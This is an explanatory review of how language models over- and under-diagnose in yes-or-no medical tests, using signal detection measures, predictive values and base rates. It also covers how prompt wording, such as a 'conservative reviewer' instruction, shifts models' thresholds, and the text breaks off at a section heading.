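# Overconfident and prompt-steered positive diagnoses by language models

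## Diagnosis as a yes-or-no question put to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Researchers have tried these models as diagnostic tools across most of medicine. *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed work in 19 clinical specialties and counted 278 studies that relied on prompting, which means steering a model through its input without changing the model itself.

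The wording of a request can push a language model toward answering that a disease is present, and the model can report high confidence in that answer even when it is wrong. A false alarm sends a healthy person for tests or treatment, and high confidence gives the doctor less reason to check it. Measuring either fault requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is easiest when the only possible answers are that the disease is present or absent. Screening takes this yes-or-no form, though doctors at the bedside mostly face the more open question of what is wrong with a patient.

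### From patient record to label

Zhou and colleagues say a diagnostic prompt typically has four parts: an instruction, some context, the patient's data and a description of the output wanted. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt with all four. It gave the model the role of a clinical decision support system, asked for the patient's risk of developing diabetes, and restricted the reply to one word, HIGH or LOW. The patient's data followed in a short list: a 50-year-old woman with six prior pregnancies, plasma glucose of 148 mg/dL, diastolic blood pressure of 72 mm Hg, a body mass index of 33.6, insulin not measured, and a couple of other values. A closing line repeated the question. Strictly, this is a forecast, since the dataset's label marks diabetes onset within five years, but the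 set-up is the same for a disease the patient already has. The prompt in *From Many to Meaningful* (2026), a test on chronic kidney disease, is even simpler. It lists features such as a history of diabetes or hypertension and restricts the reply to exactly one token, 1 for disease or 0 for none. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, a word or part of a word.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how the model splits the prompt into tokens and processes them through several dozen layers. Each layer computes an internal state for every token position, and that state can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The answer comes from the state at the last position. If the record comes before the question, information from the record reaches the answer largely through the positions that hold the question, so the question's wording probably affects the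 answer.

At the last position, the model produces a probability for every token it could write next. To get a label, Liu and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ways of writing HIGH (capitals, lower case, with or without a leading space), did the same for LOW, and chose the label with the larger total. If the HIGH variants total 0.60 and the LOW variants 0.40, the label is HIGH, as it would be if the HIGH variants totaled 0.51 or 0.99. In every run of their experiments, the HIGH and LOW variants together made up at least 0.98 of the probability.

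That 0.60 is a token probability, the probability of a word, and it may differ from the probability of diabetes. How closely the two match depends on the model's calibration, the agreement between its confidence and its accuracy. Commercial chat products often show the user only the written reply, so researchers take the label from the text. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their final probabilities then depend on that reasoning as well as on the prompt.

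A model's name alone therefore does not identify a diagnostic test. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) point out that the prompt and the scoring rule are part of the classifier in image-text models for tuberculosis, which score a chest X-ray by how well it matches written descriptions. For measurement purposes, the same model with a different prompt is a new test with its own error rates.

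### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model labels positive. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model labels negative, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity. The positive rate is the share of all cases that the model labels positive. Researchers can compute it without knowing the correct diagnoses, so it is useful for comparing two wordings of a prompt, but it doesn't show which labels are right.

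A patient with a positive result needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive labels that are correct. People often confuse it with sensitivity. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* uses the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. About 86% of patients with prostate cancer test positive, but a positive result doesn't make cancer almost certain, because the PPV also depends on how many healthy men test positive, and there are far more healthy men than men with prostate cancer.

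How many more is a matter of the base rate, or prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. Write p for the base rate, H for sensitivity and F for the false-positive rate. Then

positive rate = pH + (1 − p)F

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

When a disease is rare, false positives far outnumber true positives. One classifier in the pilot study *Conversational speech for respiratory triage in primary care* had a sensitivity of 72.2% and a specificity of 63.5%. Its PPV was 67.5% on a test set with equal numbers of the two classes. At a base rate of 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 18%.

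That calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that they can vary with the population. This variation seems important for language and image models. When Akhtar and colleagues kept the same tuberculosis images but replaced the healthy comparison group with people who had some other illness, all four of their models got worse at telling the groups apart. The area under the curve (the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing) fell by between 0.075 and 0.306. Specificity measured on healthy people will therefore tend to be higher than the model's specificity in a clinic, where nearly every patient has some illness.

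In studies of language models, over-diagnosis means giving a positive label to somebody without the condition. Some medical writing uses the word in the same way. Merten, Cwik and colleagues (2017), in *Overdiagnosis of mental disorders in children and adolescents (in developed countries)*, define it as a diagnosis given although the criteria were not met, and add that such errors must outnumber missed cases. In cancer screening, the word usually has a different meaning. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* defines it as the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the person. For example, a scan that correctly identifies a tiny, harmless tumour is over-diagnosis in the screening sense.

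### Separating discriminability from the threshold

A model can produce many false positives for two reasons. It may be poor at distinguishing ill people from healthy ones, or it may distinguish them reasonably well but answer yes on weak evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, measures each separately. Researchers have long applied it to doctors too. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* uses it to study the decision to refer a patient for suspected cancer.

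The theory supposes that each case produces some amount of evidence for disease. The amounts follow one bell curve for ill patients and another for healthy patients. Ill patients produce more evidence on average, but the curves overlap. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, where c = 0. The model answers yes more readily when c is negative and less readily when it is positive.

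Both numbers come from sensitivity and the false-positive rate. As Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the formulas,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* has a toy example with 20 hits, 5 misses, 10 false alarms and 15 correct rejections. H is therefore 0.8 and F is 0.4, which makes z(H) 0.842, z(F) −0.253 and d′ 1.095. The same figures give a c of about −0.29, a mild lean toward yes.

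Signal detection theory can be applied to a language model without assuming that the model contains two bell curves and a cut-off. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, uses the theory as a measuring framework and states that the mapping is functional, not literal. The numbers also describe only the model's answers, not all the information inside it. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on models' internal states and found that they could separate human-written from AI-written texts well, even though the same models could not do so in their answers. A low d′ may mean that the information is absent or that it fails to reach the answer.

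### One thousand patients

Suppose a model with d′ = 1.5 diagnoses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Inverting the formulas for d′ and c, as *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) does for a memory task, gives sensitivity as the share of a standard normal curve below d′/2 − c and the false-positive rate as the share below −d′/2 − c. At c = 0, these points are 0.75 and −0.75, so sensitivity is 77.3% and the false-positive rate is 22.7%. If a change of wording moves the threshold to c = −0.5 and changes nothing else, the points become 1.25 and −0.25, and the rates rise to 89.4% and 40.1%.

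| | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients labelled positive (of 100) | 77 | 89 |
| Patients without the disease labelled positive (of 900) | 204 | 361 |
| All positive labels | 281 | 451 |
| PPV | 27% | 20% |

The totals are sums of unrounded figures. The model now answers yes more often but is no better at distinguishing ill people from healthy ones. It finds 12 more ill patients but also flags 157 more healthy people, which is about 13 false alarms for each extra case found.

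Whether 13 false alarms per case is too many depends on the disease. That number might be acceptable for a fatal but curable illness with an inexpensive follow-up test. Liu and colleagues cite the standard rule from medical decision theory, which sets the probability of disease at which to treat at harm / (harm + benefit), where harm is the harm of treating a healthy person and benefit is the gain from treating an ill one. A low threshold can therefore be right when the benefit far exceeds the harm. The worry with language models is that a phrase in the prompt may shift the threshold when nobody chose it for that purpose.

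At c = 0, the threshold favors neither answer, but the model still makes 204 false positives and misses only 23 cases, because 900 of the 1,000 patients don't have the disease. Merten and colleagues propose testing for a bias toward yes by checking whether false positives outnumber misses, but this can happen without any bias. To detect a bias, one has to compare the false positive rate among patients without the disease with the miss rate among patients who have it.

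### How a test set can hide a low threshold

The figure in headlines is usually accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct. Here is the same model, with the same two thresholds, on test sets with different shares of ill patients.

| Share of ill patients in the test set | Accuracy at c = 0 | Accuracy at c = −0.5 | PPV at c = 0 | PPV at c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 63% | 27% | 20% |
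| 50% | 77% | 75% | 77% | 69% |
| 80% | 77% | 84% | 93% | 90% |

On the set where 80% of patients are ill, the lower threshold appears to improve accuracy by about six percentage points. The two thresholds are equally accurate when about 59% of patients are ill. Above that share, a prompt that only makes the model answer yes more often will raise its accuracy, and someone tuning prompts on such a set would keep it.

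Test sets differ this much in practice. In Akhtar and colleagues' audit, tuberculosis prevalence ranged from 5.5% to 50.8% across the five groups of chest X-rays. For *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected varied and difficult images from inside the bladder and urinary tract, 80.3% of them abnormal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model since replaced, detected lesions with 82.3% accuracy, 99.7% sensitivity and 10.3% specificity. Answering "lesion" for every image would have given 80.3% accuracy. On the same images, OpenAI's o3 had a lower sensitivity (92%) but a specificity of 73.1%, and it was plainly better at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

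Two models can also have nearly the same accuracy but err in opposite directions. In *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues (2026) showed heart tracings from 264 children, 54.5% of them with a clinically significant abnormality, to chat products available in November 2025. ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 was right on 61.0% and Gemini 3 on 60.2%, but ChatGPT labelled 97 of the tracings abnormal and Gemini 191. Sensitivity was 47.9% for ChatGPT and 79.9% for Gemini, and specificity was 76.7% and 36.7%, giving a c of about +0.39 and −0.59. Neither discriminates well (d′ is roughly 0.7 and 0.5). If the same rates held in a population with 10% abnormal tracings, ChatGPT would be right 74% of the time and Gemini 41%. Saraç and colleagues warn against relying on accuracy in a sample with so many abnormal cases.

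Sensitivity alone is, if anything, easier to inflate, since a model that answers yes for every patient scores 100%. In the same study, Gemini flagged all 22 urgent arrhythmias, but also 169 of the 242 tracings that were not urgent. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that judges damage to buildings, concludes more generally that ordinary classification metrics cannot distinguish a model that has learned something from one that has only become more likely to answer yes. It counts a change as a pure threshold shift when the criterion, c, moves by more than 0.10 and discriminability, d′, moves by no more than 0.10.

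In Liu and colleagues' diabetes results, the split shows that all four models leaned toward HIGH when the prompt didn't mention the consequences of either error. These were older open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The formulas above give the last two columns.

| Model | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% | 1.47 | −1.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% | 1.15 | −0.60 |
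| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% | 1.34 | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% | 1.40 | −0.78 |

Conventional statistical classifiers reach an area under the curve of about 0.83 on these patients, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35 if the two bell curves are equally wide. So the language models separate future diabetics from the rest about as well as conventional methods do, but they differ in their low threshold for answering HIGH. In a population of 1,000 with 100 future diabetics, Qwen-2.5-7B would, at its measured rates, label 746 people positive, 98 of them correctly.

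The second decimal place of d′ and c, and sometimes the first, may be unreliable. The formulas assume that the curves for ill and healthy cases are equally wide. Cacioli tested this assumption on three small models answering factual questions and found it false in all 42 conditions, with the evidence for correct answers always spread more widely than the evidence for wrong ones. In his data, a threshold shift that raised z(F) by 0.5 might raise z(H) by only 0.3. The computed d′ would then drop by 0.2 although the evidence had not changed, and the rule in *FearCaut-Qwen* would classify the change as a large threshold shift with a smaller change in discrimination, rather than a pure threshold shift. Dong and colleagues also stress that c depends on the mix of cases in the test, so a c of −0.6 does not mean the same readiness to say yes on heart tracings as on diabetes records. It is safest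 to compare c between two prompts given to one model on the same patients.

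## How often models over-diagnose, and when they do the opposite

Language models over-diagnose in some published tests and under-diagnose in others, and the same model can do both. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model since replaced, to list psychiatric patients' diagnoses, it listed more wrong ones than right ones. When others asked it yes-or-no questions about intensive care patients, it missed half of their diseases. There is no single rate of over-diagnosis, so each figure below has to be read with the design of its test in mind.

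### Open lists of psychiatric diagnoses

A study at the University of California San Francisco found some of the clearest over-diagnosis. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in the journal *Psychiatry Research*. The researchers took 93 case descriptions from a casebook for the DSM-5-TR, the American manual of psychiatric disorders. They used some of the cases to refine their prompts and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the others. With direct prompting, the model read the case and named the likely diagnoses. GPT-4o found about 77% of the casebook's diagnoses this way, but only about 40% of the diagnoses it gave were correct (its PPV).

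In the other arm of the study, instead of asking the models for a diagnosis, the researchers turned the decision trees in a professional handbook into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time, and followed the answers to a diagnosis. The PPV rose to about 65%, while sensitivity fell to about 71%. If these averages are treated as pooled rates, then for every 100 diagnoses truly present, direct prompting produces 77 right answers and about 116 wrong ones, and the trees produce 71 right and about 38 wrong. Most of the wrong diagnoses could therefore be avoided with the loss of only six correct ones. But the trees both changed the form of the question and supplied expert rules, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also had to reword some questions because the models misread clinical terms or confused substance use with the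 side effects of medicines.

The same group later tested newer models on 106 cases from the casebook, with 163 intended diagnoses between them. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, report these results for direct prompting:

| Model (all 2025) | Diagnoses listed | Right | Wrong | Missed | Sensitivity | PPV |
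|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 257 | 124 | 133 | 39 | 77% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 233 | 125 | 108 | 38 | 75% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 213 | 127 | 86 | 36 | 79% | 63% |
| o3-pro | 183 | 135 | 48 | 28 | 82% | 76% |

The percentages are averages over cases, so they differ slightly from what the counts give. Every model listed more diagnoses than the 163 present, from 12% more for o3-pro to 58% more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models that reason before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, made fewer errors of both kinds, which suggests that they discriminated better and weren't merely more reluctant to name a disorder. (A follow-up prompt that made the models check their own lists raised the PPV further.)

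Specificity is not a useful measure here because it counts every disorder that a model correctly leaves off its list. The manual contains hundreds of disorders, so any of these models would score close to 100%, even if it gave most patients one diagnosis too many.

The prompt also stated that the patient had "one or more" psychiatric diagnoses, which was false for one case in the set. All four models gave that patient at least one diagnosis. A single case can't show whether they would have answered "none" if the prompt had allowed it. Nearly everyone in the casebook is ill, so the study measures surplus diagnoses in psychiatric patients. It provides little evidence about false diagnoses in healthy people, which are the more worrying error for someone who describes a bad month to a chatbot.

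### Yes-or-no questions about overdose and heart disease

Specificity is easy to compute when the question concerns one condition. In *Large Language Models for Drug Overdose Prediction from Longitudinal Medical Records*, Al Nahian, Delcher and colleagues (2025) gave two models the insurance records of 900 patients and asked whether each would have a drug overdose within a set period. Three hundred did. Half of the other 600 had been exposed to opioids or stimulants through a prescription or a use disorder. When given a full description of each visit and asked about a 30-day period, MedGemma-27B, a Google model with extra training on medical text, had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 27.5%. It labelled about 699 of the 900 patients positive. GPT-4o labelled about 287 positive, close to the actual 300, with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 80%.

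MedGemma's false positives were concentrated among the exposed patients. In the seven-day version of the test, it flagged 89% of those who had been exposed to opioids or stimulants but did not overdose, while GPT-4o flagged 26%. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that MedGemma's medical training made it treat exposure as a strong sign of overdose. That may explain some of the false positives but not all of them, because MedGemma also flagged half of the patients with no such exposure. The study also did not compare MedGemma with the same model before its medical training.

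In one test of the record's layout, the researchers replaced the visit-by-visit history with counts of each diagnosis, procedure and drug. MedGemma's sensitivity on the 30-day question fell from 88% to 60%, and its specificity rose from 27.5% to 60.5%. These rates give a criterion (c) that moved from −0.89 to 0.00, while discriminability (d′) barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. Under the rule in *FearCaut-Qwen*, this is a pure threshold shift. GPT-4o's criterion moved in the same direction but much less, from +0.35 to +0.58.

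MedGemma's discrimination was weak even though the counts it was given contained plenty of information it hadn't been using. After Al Nahian and colleagues trained it further on 900 other patients (fine-tuning), its d′ on the 30-day summaries rose to about 2.0, with a specificity of 96% and almost the same sensitivity as before.

According to the study, fewer than 1% of the general population have an overdose. At a base rate of 1%, the measured sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 1.2% for MedGemma and 2.8% for GPT-4o. Specificity would probably be higher in the general population, because fewer people without an overdose would have been exposed to opioids or stimulants, but nearly all positive diagnoses would still be false.

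*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (Maliha and Kabir, 2026) found a similar tendency to over-diagnose heart disease, though with far fewer patients. It used 30 test patients and two models, identified only as GPT and Gemini. The reported percentages imply that 15 patients had the disease and 15 did not. Each model found 14 of the 15 patients with the disease, but Gemini also diagnosed it in 11 of the 15 without it, and GPT in nine. The PPV was 56% for Gemini and 61% for GPT.

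The tendency to over-diagnose disappeared when the prompt included solved examples, half of patients who were ill and half of patients who were not. With 15 examples, GPT found 11 ill patients and wrongly flagged four others. Its d′ stayed at 1.25, while its criterion moved from −0.88 to zero. Gemini's false positives fell from 11 to one, but it then missed five ill patients. The samples are too small for these results to be reliable. Gemini's original specificity of 4 in 15, for example, is statistically compatible with a true value of about 8% to 55%.

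The patient descriptions may also have contributed to the false positives. A language model wrote them from a table of measurements, and in the published example it added a comment that a blood pressure of 138 was slightly elevated and might add to the patient's cardiovascular risk. Several remarks like this about a healthy patient could make a model more likely to answer yes. Maliha and Kabir didn't compare results from the descriptions with results from the numbers alone.

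### How one false alarm per scan adds up

*Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?* (Sozer, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme figure in this literature. In late 2024, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early vision model from xAI called Grok on 35,711 brain MRI slices from 500 patients. They showed the models one slice at a time and asked whether it was abnormal. An MRI examination produces several sequences, each made with different scanner settings and, in this study, containing about 20 slices. Grok called only one of the 299 sequences from normal brains normal.

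The researchers counted a sequence as abnormal if the model flagged any slice in it, so Grok got that result without answering yes to everything. Its specificity on single slices was 71.6%. If its errors were independent, it would get through 20 normal slices without a false alarm only about once in 800 tries (0.716²⁰). Grok also missed 59% of the abnormal slices. It flagged 31% of all slices when 20% were abnormal, and its PPV was 26%. Its main fault was that it could hardly tell normal slices from abnormal ones (d′ is about 0.35).

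Under the same rule, Gemini called 31% of the normal sequences normal and GPT-4o 42.5%. Refusals raised GPT-4o's figure, because it didn't answer for 28% of slices and an unanswered slice couldn't count as a false alarm. The rule is defensible because a small tumour may be visible on only a couple of slices, but it turns a moderate error rate per question into a near-certain error per patient. Something similar would happen to a healthy person who asked a chatbot about 20 diseases in turn.

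### Tests in which models missed disease

The strongest evidence of under-diagnosis comes from intensive care. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in an intensive care unit and asked whether the patient had a particular disease, out of 200 candidates. The prompt required a yes or no answer even when the model was uncertain. All 13 models were better at recognising that a disease was absent than that it was present, by 30 to 50 percentage points. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 85%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 35% and 75%. Patients labelled "healthy" were only free of the disease in question, since all the patients were in intensive care.

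Some of this gap probably comes from the choice of cases. One of the three tasks paired patients who had the same disease but very different records. Since every patient was ill, the task could add misses but no false positives. The labels are hospital diagnosis codes, and some are for conditions that can have little effect on blood tests and vital signs, such as degeneration of the neck vertebrae. If a disease is uncommon and the model has no evidence either way, no is the better answer. However, three physicians who reviewed sample cases judged the measurements sufficient for a diagnosis, so missing information may not explain much of the gap.

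Yu and colleagues also tried different cut-offs on the confidence figure that each model gave with its answer. False positives and false negatives became equally frequent when the cut-off was between 0.43 and 0.48 instead of 0.5, and GPT-4o's sensitivity rose from 52% to 65%. So the models under-diagnosed partly because the 0.5 cut-off was slightly too high, and their confidence figures contained information that their yes-or-no answers did not.

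The models' written explanations sometimes suggested the opposite, that false positives would be common on the benchmark. In one published error, a Gemini 2.5 model diagnosed a sleep disorder in a barely conscious patient and gave avoiding underdiagnosis as a reason. Two other models gave much the same reason for diagnosing blocked arteries and worn neck vertebrae.

Models can also miss personality disorders. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models transcribed interviews in which seven Polish speakers told their life stories. Three had borderline personality disorder (unstable moods, relationships and self-image), three had narcissistic personality disorder and one was healthy. Each model diagnosed each person three times, and the prompt included a reminder that "no disorder" was a possible answer. GPT-4o called the six people with a disorder healthy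 in 10 of 18 attempts. GPT-4.1 did so in five, and the versions of GPT-5 in two or three each.

Most other models rarely called an ill person healthy. The published rates imply that the 16 models did so in about 31 of 288 attempts, and the GPT models account for at least 23 of those. Naming the wrong disorder was more common. The models recognised borderline disorder in 98% of attempts, but 27% of their borderline diagnoses were wrong. They recognised narcissistic disorder in only 3.5% of attempts, and they diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times although nobody in the study had it. They therefore over-diagnosed borderline and avoidant disorders and under-diagnosed narcissistic disorder in the same few patients.

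Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models avoid the word "narcissistic" because it is an insult in everyday speech and training has rewarded them for being agreeable. In support, they note that the models often rated the severity of these patients' disorders correctly but gave the wrong diagnosis. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, which could be done by asking for the same diagnosis under a neutral name or checking each diagnostic criterion separately. The three narcissistic patients' stories may also have been hard to classify, since human experts identified the disorder in only a third of their attempts.

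In a larger psychiatric study, *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) examined why models miss diagnoses. They used 555 interviews about stressful experiences and took the participants' diagnoses from a separate structured clinical interview. Of the participants, 27.0% had an anxiety disorder, 14.6% had depression and 22.5% had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Five models each wrote a short explanation before answering yes or no for each condition. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy on depression, at 86%, but answering no for everyone would have scored 85.4%.

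Zhu and colleagues then counted words in GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations. When the model missed an anxiety disorder, its explanation contained more symptom words than when it found one (4.2 on average against 3.5) and more mentions of coping, social support or preserved functioning (1.3 against 0.7). The researchers conclude that the model often identified the symptoms but gave them less weight when the person seemed to be managing.

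There are two reasons to doubt this. First, an explanation for a "no" often lists the symptoms that are absent. The study's example of a negative answer says there are no clear reports of low mood, anhedonia (loss of pleasure) or hopelessness, and all three terms are on the list of symptom words. Unless the counting excluded negated phrases, some of the symptoms counted as "noticed" were ones the model had ruled out. Second, signs of coping are real evidence against a disorder. In the study's regressions, protective language lowered the odds of the model answering "yes" for anxiety (standardised coefficient −0.53), but it also went with a lower chance of actually having an anxiety disorder (−0.45). The model seems to have overweighted protective language more for depression, where the coefficients were −0.78 for the model's answer and −0.48 for actually having the disorder.

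Not every model in this study leaned toward answering no. GPT-4o Mini was right about anxiety in only 49% of cases, which means it made about 280 errors. Only 150 people had an anxiety disorder, so at most 150 of those errors were missed diagnoses. The model must therefore have wrongly diagnosed at least 130 people, nearly a third of those without the disorder.

### What separates the two groups

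The yes-or-no studies that report both sensitivity and specificity can be compared on one scale. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas for d′ and c.

| Test | Model | Truly ill | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, Maliha and Kabir | Gemini | 50% | 93% | 27% | 56% | 0.88 | −1.06 |
| | GPT | 50% | 93% | 40% | 61% | 1.25 | −0.88 |
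| Overdose in 30 days, Al Nahian and colleagues | MedGemma-27B | 33% | 88% | 28% | 38% | 0.58 | −0.89 |
| | GPT-4o | 33% | 56% | 80% | 59% | 1.00 | +0.35 |
| Brain MRI slices, Sozer and colleagues | Grok | 20% | 41% | 72% | 26% | 0.35 | +0.40 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20% | 32% | 85% | 34% | 0.57 | +0.75 |
| | GPT-4o, answered slices | 20% | 30% | 86% | 35% | 0.54 | +0.80 |
| Intensive care, Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o | varies by task | 50% | 85% | — | 1.04 | +0.52 |
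| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | varies by task | 35% | 75% | — | 0.28 | +0.53 |

The choice of model matters, because MedGemma and GPT-4o leaned in opposite directions on the same overdose records, as did ChatGPT and Gemini on the children's heart tracings that Saraç and colleagues used. A model's lean on one task is also a poor guide to its lean on another. GPT-4o leans toward answering no in all three of its rows and called many people with personality disorders healthy, but it also produced three wrong psychiatric diagnoses for every two right ones.

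The form of the answer may explain GPT-4o's inconsistency. An open request for diagnoses invites a list, and each item could be a false positive, whereas a question about one named disease can produce at most one. The improvement from decision trees fits this explanation, but the trees also added expert rules, which could account for it. Nobody has yet tested the same model on the same cases with both an open request and a series of yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no format doesn't always prevent over-diagnosis, given the results for heart disease and for Liu and colleagues' diabetes patients, where all four models tended to answer yes.

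The records also differ in what they contain. The diabetes, heart-disease and overdose records consist largely of known risk factors, such as high glucose, chest pain or opioid prescriptions, and most of the models tested on them leaned toward yes. Intensive-care measurements show that a person is very sick but may not point to the disease in question, and the models tested on them leaned toward no. Perhaps the models answer yes when a record contains something associated with the disease, without accounting for how many people with that risk factor never develop it. MedGemma's 89% false-positive rate among exposed patients supports this explanation. The shift in its answers when counts replaced the full history does too, although that shift shows only that layout matters, not why.

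The share of ill patients only partly explains which way models lean. Models lean more toward yes in the tests with more ill patients, but MedGemma and GPT-4o saw the same patients and still differed by 1.2 in c. Medical training may also affect this. The two medically trained models in *SUP-MIMIC* found more disease than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size, but both still leaned toward no, and most of their advantage came from better discrimination. None of these studies isolated the effect of the question's wording, which can also shift a model toward yes.

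The newest models in the studies above date from late 2025 and have since been replaced, so the exact rates are out of date. In studies that compared generations, false positives and missed diagnoses both tended to fall. OpenAI's models called fewer ill people healthy with each generation in the personality-disorder study, and in the San Francisco casebook o3-pro listed less than half as many wrong diagnoses as GPT-4.1 while missing fewer real ones. A model that is better at telling who has a condition makes fewer errors of both kinds, wherever its threshold for diagnosing is set, but it can still be biased toward over-diagnosis or under-diagnosis.

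## How the wording of the prompt moves the threshold

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers must give the same model the same cases twice and change only the prompt. Few studies of diagnosis do this, so some of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as finding errors in clinical notes or guessing whether a person or an AI wrote a text. When a study reports enough data, d′ and c show whether the new wording changed how well the model told the cases apart or only how readily it said yes.

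### An instruction to be cautious

The largest measured effect comes from telling a model to be careful about saying yes. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on whether clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese contained a medical error. A positive answer means that the note contains an error, not that the patient has a disease, but the model still has to judge whether a diagnosis or treatment fits the facts. Most of the notes come in pairs that differ by one sentence, which is correct in only one of the two.

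The neutral prompt began "You are a skilled medical doctor". The conservative prompt began "You are a conservative medical reviewer", asked only for a "significant medical error", and told the model to prefer "no error" when a note was incomplete or ambiguous. The table gives results for five of the models on one English test set, which has 311 notes with an error and 286 without. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas for d′ and c.

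| Model | Prompt | Notes flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | neutral | 75% | 84% | 65% | 0.61 | −0.68 |
| | conservative | 14% | 19% | 8% | 0.53 | +1.14 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | neutral | 70% | 78% | 61% | 0.50 | −0.53 |
| | conservative | 19% | 26% | 13% | 0.49 | +0.90 |
| Qwen 3-32B | neutral | 80% | 86% | 73% | 0.43 | −0.84 |
| | conservative | 44% | 52% | 35% | 0.43 | +0.16 |
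| Gemma 3-27B | neutral | 93% | 94% | 92% | 0.15 | −1.50 |
| | conservative | 42% | 46% | 37% | 0.24 | +0.21 |
| Qwen 3-8B | neutral | 86% | 89% | 83% | 0.30 | −1.08 |
| | conservative | 14% | 15% | 13% | 0.10 | +1.08 |

The criterion moved by 1.0 to 2.2, while d′ moved by at most 0.2. By the rule in *FearCaut-Qwen*, all of these models except Qwen 3-8B show a pure threshold shift. MedGemma's false alarms fell from about 185 to 23, but the number of errors it found also fell, from 261 to 59 out of 311. About half the notes contained an error, so MedGemma went from flagging far too many notes to flagging far too few.

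Seven of the 15 models reversed in this way on at least one of the four test sets, flagging 60% or more of the notes under the neutral prompt and fewer than 40% under the conservative one. Others hardly reacted. Three of the smallest, Gemma 3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2-3B, still flagged between 89% and 97% of the English notes in the table's test set when told to be conservative. An instruction to be careful can therefore move the threshold, but only testing a given model will show how far.

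The two prompts differ in the role they give the model, the size of error that counts, and the advice for doubtful cases, and we can't tell from the study which of these moved the threshold. Changing "error" to "significant medical error" also changes the question, because a model that cleared a note with a trivial error would then be following instructions, even though the scoring would count a miss.

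None of the models was good at the task under either prompt. Zhang and Beheshti counted how often a model got both notes of a pair right, and 13 of the 15 did so in fewer than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from independent coin flips. This comparison understates the models' ability a little, because two nearly identical notes tend to get the same answer, which makes it rarer to get both right but also rarer to get both wrong. Gemma 3-27B got both right in about 10% of pairs, and its sensitivity and specificity imply that it got both wrong in only about 4%, so it had some ability to tell the notes apart, though very little. When models flagged both notes of an English pair, they quoted the sentence that was actually wrong in 70% of such pairs on average, so they often found the relevant sentence but misjudged whether it was correct.

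All 15 models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model from August 2025, did better on the English notes, getting both right in 42% of pairs.

### Describing one disease

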